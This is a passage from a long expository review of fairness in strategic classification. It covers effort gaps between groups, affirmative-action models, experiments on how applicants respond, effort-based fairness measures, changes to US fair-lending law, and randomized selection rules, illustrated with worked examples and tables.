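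In this model, parity always makes the disadvantaged group try harder, although critics of affirmative action often argue that it weakens competition and so reduces effort. Parity makes both groups try harder if there are more places than advantaged candidates and the square root of the cost ratio is smaller than the share of candidates selected. Both conditions hold in the example with places for 60% of candidates. Advantaged candidates can no longer beat weaker competitors with little effort, so the selected candidates are better on average than in open competition. When places are scarce, parity makes the selected candidates worse on average.

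But the extra places do little for the disadvantaged candidates' welfare. Those who win a place worth 200 put in about 200 worth of effort, so they end up hardly better off than if they hadn't tried. This follows from the assumption that everyone in a group finds it equally hard to reach the bar. In a real group, some people could reach it with less effort, so winning a place would leave them better off.

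The sudden withdrawal of a whole group also depends on a large reward. With small rewards, people adjust their effort gradually, and the institution's precision in judging each group matters more. In the paper's simulations, the results came close to the theoretical limit at a reward of 100, with $C$ equal to 1 in the advantaged group.

Even then, a population may not settle into this pattern. When simulated candidates responded only to the previous year's bar, they competed harder each year until one group dropped out, then the other did, and the cycle began again. On average, both groups made more effort than they would at equilibrium. When candidates responded to the bars from all previous years, average effort settled at the equilibrium level.

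### When success is worth less to one group

People may also hold back because they expect less from winning. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, study a contest between two groups with the same abilities and the same cost of effort. The only difference is that the disadvantaged group values a place at a fraction $\rho$ of what the other group does. One possible reason is lower pay. The paper reports that American women earned 83.1% of what men earned in 2021.

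A candidate's score is her starting ability plus her effort, and the highest scorers win the available places. With many candidates, the equilibrium has a single bar $t$. Anyone whose ability plus valuation of a place is at least $t$ makes just enough effort to reach the bar, and everyone else makes none. At this bar, the number of people willing to compete equals the number of places.

In the simplest case, everyone starts with zero ability, so everyone needs the same effort $t$ to win. Suppose the groups are of equal size, 10% of candidates can win, and valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the advantaged group and from 0 to $\rho$ in the disadvantaged group. The paper's formulas give these results.

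| $\rho$ | Effort needed to win | Advantaged selected | Disadvantaged selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.976 | 0.89 | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 20% | 0% |

The required effort is equal in every row, so the social gap is zero and all winners make the same effort. Yet if the disadvantaged group values a place 20% less, none of its members compete. Even a 2.4% difference lowers its selection rate to four fifths of the other group's, the level at which a common American guideline treats a hiring process as possibly discriminatory. The institution also loses, because weaker competition lets people win with less merit.

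The effect is this sharp partly because everyone starts out with the same ability. If ability is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, a group that values places 20% less is still selected at about 47% of the other group's rate. It withdraws completely only if $\rho$ falls below about 0.37. The effect could also reverse, since Celis and colleagues note that disadvantaged people may value credit, housing or education more than others do because they have fewer alternatives.

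Valuing an outcome less affects a person's choice in the same way as needing more effort to reach it, so we can't tell the two apart from records of who tried. The remedies differ, though. When the problem is low valuation, flexible hours and affordable childcare, which Celis and colleagues mention, can make a job worth more to the women who get it.

### When low expectations confirm themselves

How much people gain from effort also depends on whether the institution notices it. Economists studied this problem long before strategic classification existed. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who can't observe workers' qualifications directly and so rely partly on beliefs about each worker's group.

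An invented example shows how such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. A job is worth 1 to a worker. In each of two identical groups, the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1. Qualified workers have a 40% chance of clearly passing a test, and unqualified workers have a 70% chance of clearly failing it. All other results are unclear. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 from an unqualified one.

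- If the employer believes that 70% of a group is qualified, it hires people with unclear results. Qualified workers are then certain of a job and unqualified ones have a 30% chance, so becoming qualified is worth 0.7, and 70% of workers do it.
- If the employer believes that 40% of a group is qualified, it hires only people who clearly pass. Becoming qualified is then worth 0.4, and 40% of workers do it.

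The employer's beliefs about both groups are accurate. Average effort is lower in the distrusted group, at 0.08 compared with 0.245 in the trusted group. But many workers in the distrusted group qualify and still don't get hired, so the group spends more effort per job, 0.50 units compared with 0.31.

A requirement to hire both groups at equal rates might end the pattern or preserve it. The employer could respond by hiring people with unclear results from both groups, and 70% of each group would then qualify. But suppose the distrusted group is a tenth of the workforce, and the employer meets the quota by also hiring 57% of those in the group who clearly fail. Becoming qualified is then worth only 0.3 to members of that group, so 30% qualify, fewer than before the policy. Both groups are hired at a rate of 79%, but the employer's low opinion of the distrusted group is still correct.

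Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can have this result, leaving employers correctly regarding two groups as unequally productive even if the groups started out equal. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, call the good outcome "benign" and the bad one "patronising", and describe them as equally plausible in theory. The patronising outcome isn't obviously worse for the workers, who in the example get far more jobs for less effort, but it harms their qualifications and what employers believe about them.

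In a lab experiment, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created this kind of discrimination between firms and workers, then paid firms to hire from the group they had discriminated against. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. But unlike a quota, a subsidy leaves firms free to turn down workers they consider unqualified.

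*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* extends Coate and Loury's theory to rules that institutions learn from data. In this setting, a group can be trapped in low investment even if nobody starts with a stereotype. This can happen when qualified people in the two groups look different on paper, for example because referees describe competent men and women differently, and the institution must use the same rule for both groups.

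A person invests in qualifying if the expected gain exceeds her cost. That gain is the reward times the amount by which qualifying raises her chance of acceptance. Suppose the reward is 0.8 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a rule classifies one group perfectly, but accepts 75% of the other group's qualified members and 25% of its unqualified ones. In the first group, qualifying raises the chance of acceptance from 0 to 100%, so 80% of people invest. In the second, it raises the chance only from 25% to 75%, so 40% do.

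A compromise rule would lead 60% of each group to invest, but it wouldn't last. When the institution gains more from a qualified recruit than it loses from an unqualified one, a slight lead by one group would make it profitable to fit the rule more closely to that group, and the other group would fall behind. When the loss is larger than the gain, the institution keeps switching its rule from one group to the other.

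Higher costs make the trap worse. If investing costs one group 2.4 times as much as it costs the other, a third of its members would still invest under a rule that classified them perfectly. But the only stable rule is now the one that fits the other group, and under it just a sixth of them invest.

Separate rules for each group solve the problem if a perfectly accurate rule exists for each group. Otherwise, they can make it worse. In simulations based on credit scores from 2003, separate rules raised investment among white and Asian people and lowered it among Black and Hispanic people. The changes were below 3 percentage points when costs were evenly spread, but under some other assumed distributions of costs, one group had much larger losses, depending on where it started.

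### How people respond in experiments

All these models assume that people stop trying when the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) observed what people did in a loan game in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*. In three online studies with 368, 713 and 416 participants, people played small-business owners who could apply for up to ten loans. Each application cost 50 coins and paid 100 if it succeeded. Before most applications, players could spend 5 coins to try to raise their credit score by one 50-point level. In the basic version, 44% of these attempts worked.

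Some players faced a fair lending model, and others faced one whose approval rate was 20 percentage points lower for one group at every credit level. The groups were arbitrary colours in two studies and men and women in the third. The bias had no reliable effect on how often people tried to improve or how often they applied. In the first study, players made 4.11 attempts on average with either model. The estimates don't rule out a modest effect, since players in the disfavoured group could have made between 1.2 fewer and 0.4 more attempts than players facing the fair model.

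This persistence is surprising given the payoffs. An application breaks even at a 50% chance of approval, which the favoured group reached at a score of 500–550 and the disfavoured group only at 650–700. If people played their best response, many more in the disfavoured group would stop early.

Players who started with low credit also persisted. With the fair model, a player at the lowest credit level had a 15% chance of approval and lost an average of 35 coins per application. Climbing to the break-even level would take about 11 attempts, more than the game allowed, so a player who cared only about money would stop after the one compulsory application. In the first study, however, the estimates imply that the lowest starters applied only about two fewer times than the highest and tried slightly more often to improve. Lower starters reliably made more attempts to improve in three of the game's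 four versions, and reliably applied less often in three.

The stakes may have been too small to discourage anyone, since 35 coins were worth 14 cents. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that the chance to improve also kept people playing. In their earlier experiment, which didn't offer that chance, bias did affect whether people stayed. But the studies don't test the effect of unequal costs. An attempt cost the same in both groups and a successful one always raised the approval rate by 7 points, so people in both groups who kept applying had the same reason to improve.

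People who do try may also spend their effort badly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to divide ten hours of preparation for a relative's college application. Participants saw exactly how much each part of the application counted, and extra hours on the same part brought smaller gains. Of the 52 participants whose parts counted about equally, 35 found the best division, compared with only 6 of the 48 whose parts counted unequally.

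In the unequal cases, participants typically gave the most important part about two hours too little when there were two parts, and about four hours too little when there were four. Errors like these can make someone fall short after working hard, or give up because the threshold seems harder to reach than it is. The survey fixed the total at ten hours and didn't compare groups, so it can't show whether disadvantaged people make more such errors.

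Applicants who ask a chatbot for help may divide their effort differently. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the profiles of 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings and asked how each person should divide their effort. The models didn't see the decision rule. Their advice usually spread effort more evenly than the theoretical best response. In hiring, the theoretical best response was to put almost all effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 also recommended putting a good deal into education.

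On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's advice raised hiring scores by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.27 for the theoretical response, though the extra points may not have been worth the effort. For loans, the theoretical response raised scores by 0.095, while the three models' advice raised them by 0.01 or less.

The paper finds no sign that the advice widens gaps between groups, partly because at least one of the three models came within 0.03 of the theoretical gap in every comparison. This test is lenient because a real applicant would probably consult only one model. In hiring, the difference in score gains between age groups was 0.015 in theory but 0.078 with GPT-4o's advice. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the advice and that each change takes the same effort for everyone, so it can't show which applicants would find the recommended effort too much and give up.

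## When is an effort gap unfair?

Suppose Joan and Ruth both borrow from the lender with a bar of 60. Joan, from the advantaged group, starts at 55 and needs 0.05 units of effort per point, so she reaches the bar with 0.25 units. Ruth, from the disadvantaged group, starts at 45 and needs 0.06 units per point, so she reaches it with 0.90. Their files now look the same and they get the same loan, so any unfairness between them must lie in the extra 0.65 units of effort Ruth needed. Of that, 0.50 comes from starting ten points lower and 0.15 from needing an extra 0.01 units for each of her fifteen points.

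### Circumstances and choices

Luck egalitarians believe that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose, but may be worse off because of their own choices. The economist John Roemer developed this idea into a way of comparing effort. As Bell and colleagues apply it, people with the same unchosen circumstances form a "type". Because people don't choose their type, we should compare a person's effort only with that of others of the same type.

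In the earlier lists of ten applicants per group, a score of 60 would beat nine of the disadvantaged applicants but only three of the advantaged ones. By Roemer's standard, Ruth has done much better than Joan. The standard also ranks a rejected disadvantaged applicant with 58 points ahead of Joan, because that applicant beats eight of the ten in her group. A school that divided its places between the groups would be using this ranking. The ranking suits a gifted programme, where effort may itself be a reason to admit someone, as Bell and colleagues suggest. It is less suitable for a lender, because ranking high within a poor group doesn't mean an applicant can repay a loan.

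In Bell and colleagues' account, a person's type influences both their starting score and how much effort they make. If many disadvantaged people give up because the bar is too far above their starting scores, Roemer's view also implies that their low average effort is part of their circumstances and shouldn't count against them.

The weak point is the choice of types. If Ruth's parents were rich and the lender defined types by parental income, she might belong to the same type as Joan and get much less credit for reaching 60. Defining types by more circumstances makes the comparison more exact, but eventually each person is the only member of her type and can't be compared with anyone. Bell and colleagues also assume that starting scores differ because of unequal access to opportunities rather than innate ability. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept their simulation and still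 deny that the gap is unfair.

### What a person is able to reach

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that equality should concern what people can do and be. Equal resources aren't enough, because people differ in what they can do with them. A wheelchair user, for example, may need more money than other people to get around.

Ruth and Joan were both able to get the loan, but they differ in what else they could do. Suppose each has 1 unit of effort available this year, and a training certificate would take 0.5. Joan could get both the loan and the certificate, while Ruth has to choose. On Sen's view, the gap matters because Ruth loses options like this. The same gap would matter less if she had plenty of time and money to spare.

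This view also applies to people who never reach the bar. Sen distinguishes between someone who fasts and someone who starves, because only the first could have eaten. A person who needs 0.10 units of effort to get a loan but doesn't want one is in a different position from a person who wants one but needs 1.08. Neither exerts any effort, so only required effort distinguishes them. Among the existing measures, equal improvability probably comes closest to Sen's concern. It counts how many rejected people could reach the bar within a given effort budget, but doesn't measure what they would have to give up to do so.

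### When the distance reflects risk

A lender could reply that Ruth had to improve more because people with her old score default more often. Fang and colleagues accept this objection to their own measure. They write that an effort gap "is not by itself evidence of unfair treatment", because one group's rejected applicants may be further from the approval threshold for reasons relevant to repayment. They treat the gap as a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce the burden without materially weakening its legitimate risk assessment.

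For Ruth, the objection covers at most the 0.50 that comes from her lower start. The other 0.15 comes from how much effort each point takes her, which the lender's score doesn't measure. The lender didn't set that either, but it chose the features, and it may be able to find others that predict repayment equally well and take Ruth no more effort to improve than they take Joan.

Fang and colleagues motivate their measure with two "otherwise comparable" rejected applicants, one of whom needs $200 more income and the other $400. But in their main model, required effort is a fixed multiple of the shortfall in a person's score, so two people with the same predicted risk always need the same total effort. The effort gap between rejected women and rejected men in that model therefore comes entirely from a difference in predicted risk. To judge whether the gap is unfair, we would need to know whether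 the rejected women were as risky as the model predicted.

People can disagree about whether an effort gap is unfair even when the lender's predictions are accurate. Suppose Ruth would have repaid the loan at her original score of 45. The lender couldn't have known this, so it made no mistake by its own standards. But she had to spend 0.90 because other people with similar records default. A luck egalitarian would call this unfair, while a defender of risk-based lending would call it an unavoidable result of deciding with limited information. The social gap measures this kind of burden because it includes only qualified people.

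### Equal access to what?

It also matters whether Ruth gained her fifteen points by improving or by gaming. Suppose a charity subsidizes the disadvantaged group so that each point takes its members 0.05 units of effort, as it does for everyone else. Ruth saves 0.15 units either way. The subsidy also lets people in her group who start between 40 and about 43 reach the bar, which used to take them more effort than the loan was worth.

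If loan applicants qualify by learning to manage their money, the lender gains borrowers who repay, and the applicants keep the skill even if another lender rejects them. If they qualify by gaming, the lender gains borrowers who are likely to default, and the loans may hurt the applicants too. Equalizing the effort groups need to improve is therefore valuable in itself, while equalizing the effort they need to game mainly prevents one group from having an advantage.

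Equalizing effort can still be worthwhile even when the effort is wasted. If the lender has raised its cutoff to 80 to keep out gamers, qualified applicants who start at 65 need 0.90 units of effort in one group and 0.75 in the other, which seems unfair. But using features that are hard to game would be better than equalizing the wasted effort, because it would spare both groups that effort.

### Giving credit for past effort

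Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, measure the effort a person has already made, whereas most measures in this field count the effort she would still have to make. They start from the "identical CVs" problem, in which two people have the same CV but one had to work much harder for it. They object that effort defined as distance to the bar changes whenever the model changes. It is also undefined for people who have already succeeded, like Ruth and Joan.

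Their formula draws on a philosophical account of effort as a force exerted against resistance, and on Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. In place of mass, they put disadvantage outside a person's control, $m$. In place of acceleration, they put the recent trend in a relevant feature. For a household with incomes $x_1$ to $x_4$ over four years, in units of $10,000, the formula works out as

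$$E = m \cdot \sigma\left(\frac{x_4 - x_2}{2}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any trend into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no change.

Nguyen and colleagues measure effort as the acceleration of cumulative income, because with annual income, a rise that slowed down would count as negative effort. But the first year's income then doesn't appear in the formula, so the first change in income doesn't count. In their example, someone earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000, and only the last $10,000 of the increase counts.

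The larger problem is how Nguyen and colleagues set $m$. They wanted to base it on childhood poverty, but their data don't record this, so they used race, which they call an imperfect proxy. They divided each racial group's 2012 child poverty rate by the highest group's rate, which was 39% for Black children. This gives Black households an $m$ of 1 and white households, with a rate of 13%, an $m$ of one third.

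| Average change in income per year | Effort score, Black household | Effort score, white household |
|---|---|---|
| −$10,000 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| +$10,000 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| +$20,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

A Black household that loses $10,000 a year gets a higher score than a white household that gains $10,000 a year. No white household can score above one third, even if the person grew up in severe poverty.

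Nguyen and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 149 American graduates recruited online. Each participant saw either households' yearly incomes or defendants' yearly arrests, and compared one case with four others whose trend and total were each either similar or different. Participants rated how much each pair differed in trend, in total and overall, then gave each case a risk score they considered fair.

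| Correlation with | Difference in trend, income | Difference in total, income | Difference in trend, arrests | Difference in total, arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Difference in risk scores | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Participants clearly paid more attention to the trend than to the total. But they had no information about disadvantage, so the experiment tested only half of the formula. Their answers also don't show that they wanted to reward effort. A rising income suggests that a borrower will find it easier to repay, so a lender who cared only about risk would look at the trend too.

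### Two audits

The study then used the formula to audit prediction models. The personal finance data cover 704 households that answered a Federal Reserve survey every year from 2019 to 2022. Three models predicted whether a household had carried an unpaid credit card balance. (The paper describes this as missing a payment, but many people who carry a balance make every payment they owe.)

Nguyen and colleagues grouped households with similar effort scores and compared the average risk that each model predicted for men and women. Over the whole sample, the random forest's averages for the two sexes were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.99 between the lower and the higher. Among households with effort scores from 0.4 to 0.6, it was one of the least equal models. They suggest that an auditor concerned about this might prefer XGBoost, which did best in the highest effort band.

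However, XGBoost did worst of the three on the study's measure of individual fairness, which is based on whether two people's predicted risks differ by more than their efforts and total incomes do. It scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for logistic regression and 0.91 for the random forest. The comparison of men and women at higher effort also leaves out all white and Asian households, because their scores under the formula are always below 0.4.

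The criminal justice audit used Maryland court records and models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent offence within a year. Here, a falling number of arrests counts as effort. Nguyen and colleagues report that racial differences in predicted risk were generally smaller among people with higher effort scores. But white defendants can't have effort scores above a third either, so the comparisons at higher scores exclude them. The pattern may come from the effort formula rather than the models.

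### Can a record show how hard someone tried?

A better measure of disadvantage would fix only part of the problem, because records show what applicants gained, not how much effort they made. With 0.60 units of effort, Joan gains 12 points and Ruth gains 10. To give them equal credit, we would have to multiply Ruth's gain by 1.2, because she needs 1.2 times as much effort per point. A multiplier of 3, like the one the poverty rates produce, would greatly exaggerate her effort. Nobody has measured the right multiplier for real applicants, so measuring past effort depends on the same missing information as measuring required effort.

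Some effort also doesn't show up in the data. A woman who keeps her income steady while caring for a sick parent shows no improvement in recorded income, while a household's income can jump because a partner finds a job. Some participants in the experiment raised this problem, noting that retirement or a lost job might explain a fall in income. Arrest records have a similar weakness because they depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

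More detailed records, such as hours worked or courses attended, would mostly help people whose employers and colleges keep good records. If a lender rewarded rising income, people who could delay a bonus would have a reason to do so. A trend would therefore be a poor basis for deciding who gets a loan, though it can help an auditor find cases that deserve a closer look.

### What the law covers

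American law used to offer a possible way to challenge an effort gap. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, contained an "effects test" that NCLC, a consumer law organization, dates to 1977. Under this test, a lending practice could be unlawful for its discriminatory effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Fang and colleagues argue that an unjustified effort gap could count as such an effect.

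That route is closed for now. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB takes the position that the Act doesn't recognize liability for discriminatory effects. The change took effect on 21 July, and the groups that had sued in May didn't ask the court to suspend it while the case continued (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The court won't have all the written arguments until 12 January 2027. A second lawsuit followed on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

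Other laws may still apply to some loans. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that the CFPB contrasts the Act with the Fair Housing Act, which does allow claims based on effects. New Jersey has its own rule on discriminatory effects, but mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

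Two other parts of American credit law address effort more directly. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which can help them work out what to change. As Fang and colleagues point out, this duty doesn't require the necessary changes to be equally hard for different groups. Regulation B also prohibits lenders from discouraging people from applying. Rouzer writes that this had stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding Black communities when they opened branches, a practice that would have made applying harder for people there. The new rule narrows that protection to statements that show an intent to discriminate.

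According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, the EU's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make it easier to compare effort between groups. But the Act doesn't require that different groups be able to qualify with equal effort, and a lender could check its approvals and errors for bias without measuring how far rejected applicants are from the approval threshold.

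## Can the gap be avoided, and at what price?

An institution can avoid the effort gap only by giving up one of the theorems' assumptions. Milli and colleagues derive the gap for an institution that applies one fixed bar to everyone and cares only about accuracy, and for two groups that differ in starting features or in the cost of each step. Under these conditions, the disadvantaged group's qualified members need more effort on average at any bar that some of them don't already meet. The gap is "inevitable" only under these assumptions. An institution can shrink or close it by accepting less accuracy, using a separate bar for each group or making its decisions partly at random, but each option leaves different people worse off.

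### Moving the bar, or using two

The invented groups of qualified people from earlier have likelihoods spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 (advantaged) and from 0.2 to 1 (disadvantaged), and effort equals the distance to the bar. If nobody will climb more than 0.2, the most accurate common bar is 0.7. To count mistakes, we also need the number of unqualified people, which follows from the likelihoods. At a likelihood of 0.4, for example, there are six unqualified people for every four qualified ones. The table assumes the two groups are the same size and all climbing is gaming.

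| Bar, advantaged | Bar, disadvantaged | Burden, advantaged | Burden, disadvantaged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 31.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 36.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 42.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.546 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 33.2% |
| 0.833 | 0.70 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 33.0% |
| 0.767 | 0.624 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 32.2% |

Lowering the common bar to 0.5 cuts the gap from 0.081 to 0.048 but raises the lender's error rate by almost 5 percentage points. A common bar closes the gap completely only at 0.2, where the lender accepts everyone.

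Separate bars close the gap with a much smaller downside. If the advantaged group's bar stays at 0.7, a bar of about 0.546 for the disadvantaged group gives both groups a burden of 0.075. The lender then also accepts disadvantaged applicants who start between 0.346 and 0.5, and about 58% of them are unqualified.

A lender could also equalize the burdens by raising the advantaged group's bar to 0.833, which helps nobody but causes slightly fewer mistakes. The last row gives the most accurate pair of bars with equal burdens. Almost half of the reduction in the gap comes from increasing the advantaged group's burden. A regulator who demanded only equal burdens should expect something like this result.

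Separate bars reduce accuracy when they compensate for a lower start, but they can improve it when the groups differ only in costs. The lender from earlier, whose applicants face costs of 0.05 or 0.06 per point, makes no mistakes with separate bars of 80 and 76.7, so it is more accurate than with a single bar. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, make the same observation about two groups with identical qualifications. With a bar for each group, the institution can be as accurate as if nobody had reacted.

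An institution can use separate bars only if it knows who belongs to which group and is allowed to act on that information. Braverman and Garg note that it may be forbidden to do so, or may not have identified the groups. A school that reserves places for each group is in effect using separate bars. Other institutions can subsidize effort or penalize effort gaps when they train their models, with the mixed results described earlier, or they can stop using a fixed bar.

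### Making the decision partly random

A fixed cutoff gives people a strong reason to raise their scores, because a single point can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg study rules under which the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score. If that chance never rises faster than the effort needed to raise the score, nobody gains by raising it.

For the lender, this means the chance of a loan can rise by at most 5 percentage points per point of score. Suppose it rises evenly from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70. Advantaged applicants, for whom each point takes 0.05 in effort, gain nothing by raising their scores, and disadvantaged applicants, for whom each point takes 0.06, would lose by doing so. Neither group makes any effort, and two people with the same score have the same chance of a loan, whichever group they belong to.

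By comparison, a bar of 80 sorts applicants perfectly when everyone needs 0.05 of effort to gain a point and people who start at 60 or above will repay. But applicants who start between 60 and 80 then spend 0.5 of effort on average. Under the lottery they spend none, but applicants who start between 50 and 70 get the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If scores are evenly spread and a wrong decision does as much harm as a loan is worth, the total effort under the bar is twice the harm from the lottery's mistakes. No applicant is worse off on average under the lottery, so only the lender loses from using it.

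Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this for a single feature. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people exert. They show that some rule to which nobody reacts is always among the most efficient, as long as moving to a less qualified feature is free and a detour never saves effort. The proof takes any rule $f$ and replaces it with

$$g(x) = \max_y \left[f(y) - c(x, y)\right],$$

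which gives each person, without any effort, a chance equal to what they would have had left after paying for their best move. Someone who would have spent 0.75 on a certain loan gets a 25% chance for free. If she is unqualified, the decision becomes more accurate. If she is qualified, accuracy falls by 0.75 but she saves 0.75 in effort, so efficiency stays the same. The theorem fails if effort counts for less than accuracy, and a lender that ignored its applicants' effort would still prefer the bar of 80.

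The lottery doesn't help people who start lower. An applicant who starts at 55 has a 25% chance of a loan and one who starts at 65 has a 75% chance, so the lottery only replaces the gap in effort with a gap in chances. Randomness is therefore a better remedy when one group finds it harder to raise its scores than when one group starts with lower scores.

The lottery is also hard to sustain. Once no one changes their score to qualify, the lender sees true scores and could do better by secretly applying a cutoff of 60. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed cutoff creates this incentive. Competition between lenders can also give applicants a reason to raise their scores again. If people can apply to two lenders that both use the lottery, each extra point near the bottom of the range adds almost 10 percentage points to the chance of getting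 at least one loan. The law may also require that applicants with identical features get identical decisions.

Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier instead. An exam result depends partly on how well a student slept, so even a fixed cutoff gives students near it an uncertain outcome. An institution can't later remove this randomness, because it never sees the exact ability behind the result. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of passing rises by at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ per point. For the lender's applicants, a standard deviation of about 8 points would be enough to stop both groups from raising their scores.

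In the paper's main example, two groups have identical qualifications but moderately different costs. Without noise, the most accurate common bar misclassifies members of the smaller group more often, whether their costs are higher or lower, because it is closer to the best bar for the larger group. With enough noise, nobody tries to raise their score, and the rule is equally accurate for both groups. For some costs, noise can even make the institution more accurate overall. The result doesn't cover groups that start from different scores.

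### Lotteries for scarce places

A university with a fixed number of places can't lower its bar for everyone. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) study this case in *Strategic ranking*. In their model, an applicant's score is the product of her skill, her environment and a term that grows with her effort. The two groups are equally skilled, but the same effort earns the disadvantaged group a lower score because of its environment. Admission depends only on rank, so applicants work to stay ahead of those just below them. In equilibrium, they have the same chances of admission as if they had been ranked before anyone made an effort.

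The university can reduce this pressure by drawing lots among a larger group of high scorers. The table applies the model to a university with places for 20% of applicants. It uses the effort functions from one of the paper's illustrations, evenly spread skills, and an environment that lowers the disadvantaged group's scores by a fifth. The two columns on benefit minus effort are for applicants more skilled than 95% of their own group.

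| Rule | Admitted, advantaged | Admitted, disadvantaged | Benefit minus effort, advantaged | Benefit minus effort, disadvantaged | Average score of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% get in | 28.9% | 11.1% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Lottery among the top 40% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Lottery among everyone | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under strict selection, the highly skilled disadvantaged applicant spends 0.77 to get in and her advantaged counterpart spends 0.31. With a lottery among the top 40%, they spend 0.12 and 0.05. The disadvantaged applicant gains even though her chance of a place has halved, because she doesn't have to work as hard for it. Her advantaged counterpart loses, and so does the university. With a lottery among everyone, nobody makes any effort, all scores fall to zero, and both applicants are worse off than with the smaller lottery.

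Liu and colleagues prove that widening the lottery narrows the gap in benefit minus effort between equally skilled applicants from the two groups, as long as both are skilled enough to enter the draw. A lottery among all applicants also gives the disadvantaged group its highest admission rate. But with a single lottery, the average score of those admitted never rises as the lottery widens. A rule with three levels of admission chances can sometimes give the university higher scores than strict selection, for example when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest and the highest level keeps them competing. The proof assumes no differences between the groups, so it doesn't establish that one rule can both raise scores and narrow the gap.

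The model also assumes that applicants gain nothing from their effort except a better chance of admission. If they are learning something useful, a lottery that removes their reason to study could harm them. Liu and colleagues show that the average score of all applicants can be highest with an intermediate amount of randomness.

### Similar people, different treatment

A fixed bar can also treat similar members of the same group very differently. At the lender's bar of 60, an advantaged applicant who starts at 40 spends 1 unit of effort and gets the loan, while one who starts at 39.9 gives up. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed bars generally create such a jump. Their standard, individual fairness, requires the difference in treatment between two people to be at most a constant times the difference in their features. A fixed bar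 fails this test in effort and in outcome, however large the constant, unless the bar is so low that everyone can reach it.

Only exerted effort jumps between these two applicants. Their required efforts are 1 and 1.005, which are as similar as their scores. Neither applicant ends up better off than the other, because the one who gets the loan exerts effort equal to its full value to her. The stronger complaint is about the outcome, since one of two nearly identical people has a loan and the other doesn't.

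Zuo and Khalili solve the problem by drawing the threshold at random from a range. They limit the probability that it falls in any narrow part of the range, and use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution within that limit. In their model, unlike in Braverman and Garg's lottery, people respond after the threshold is drawn, so they still make an effort to reach it. Two similar people have similar prospects before the draw, but once the threshold is known, their outcomes can again differ sharply.

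They tested this on 5,000 simulated people drawn from the distributions of Black and white borrowers' credit scores, and on 18,692 law students. The next table shows F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and the largest ratio between any two people's difference in expected outcome and their difference in features.

| Data and rule | F1 | Largest relative difference | Gap in acceptance rates between racial groups |
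|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, fixed bar | 0.986 | 4.42 | 0.355 |
| Credit scores, most random bar tested | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.355 |
| Law students, fixed bar | 0.680 | 3.16 | 0.443 |
| Law students, least random bar tested | 0.587 | 0.56 | 0.476 |
| Law students, most random bar tested | 0.545 | 0.18 | 0.350 |

Smoother treatment reduces accuracy slightly on the credit data but considerably on the law school data, and it doesn't reliably reduce the differences between groups. Zuo and Khalili can constrain those differences directly, but on the credit data, cutting the gap in acceptance rates to 0.05 lowered F1 to 0.756.

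### Limiting the difference in effort

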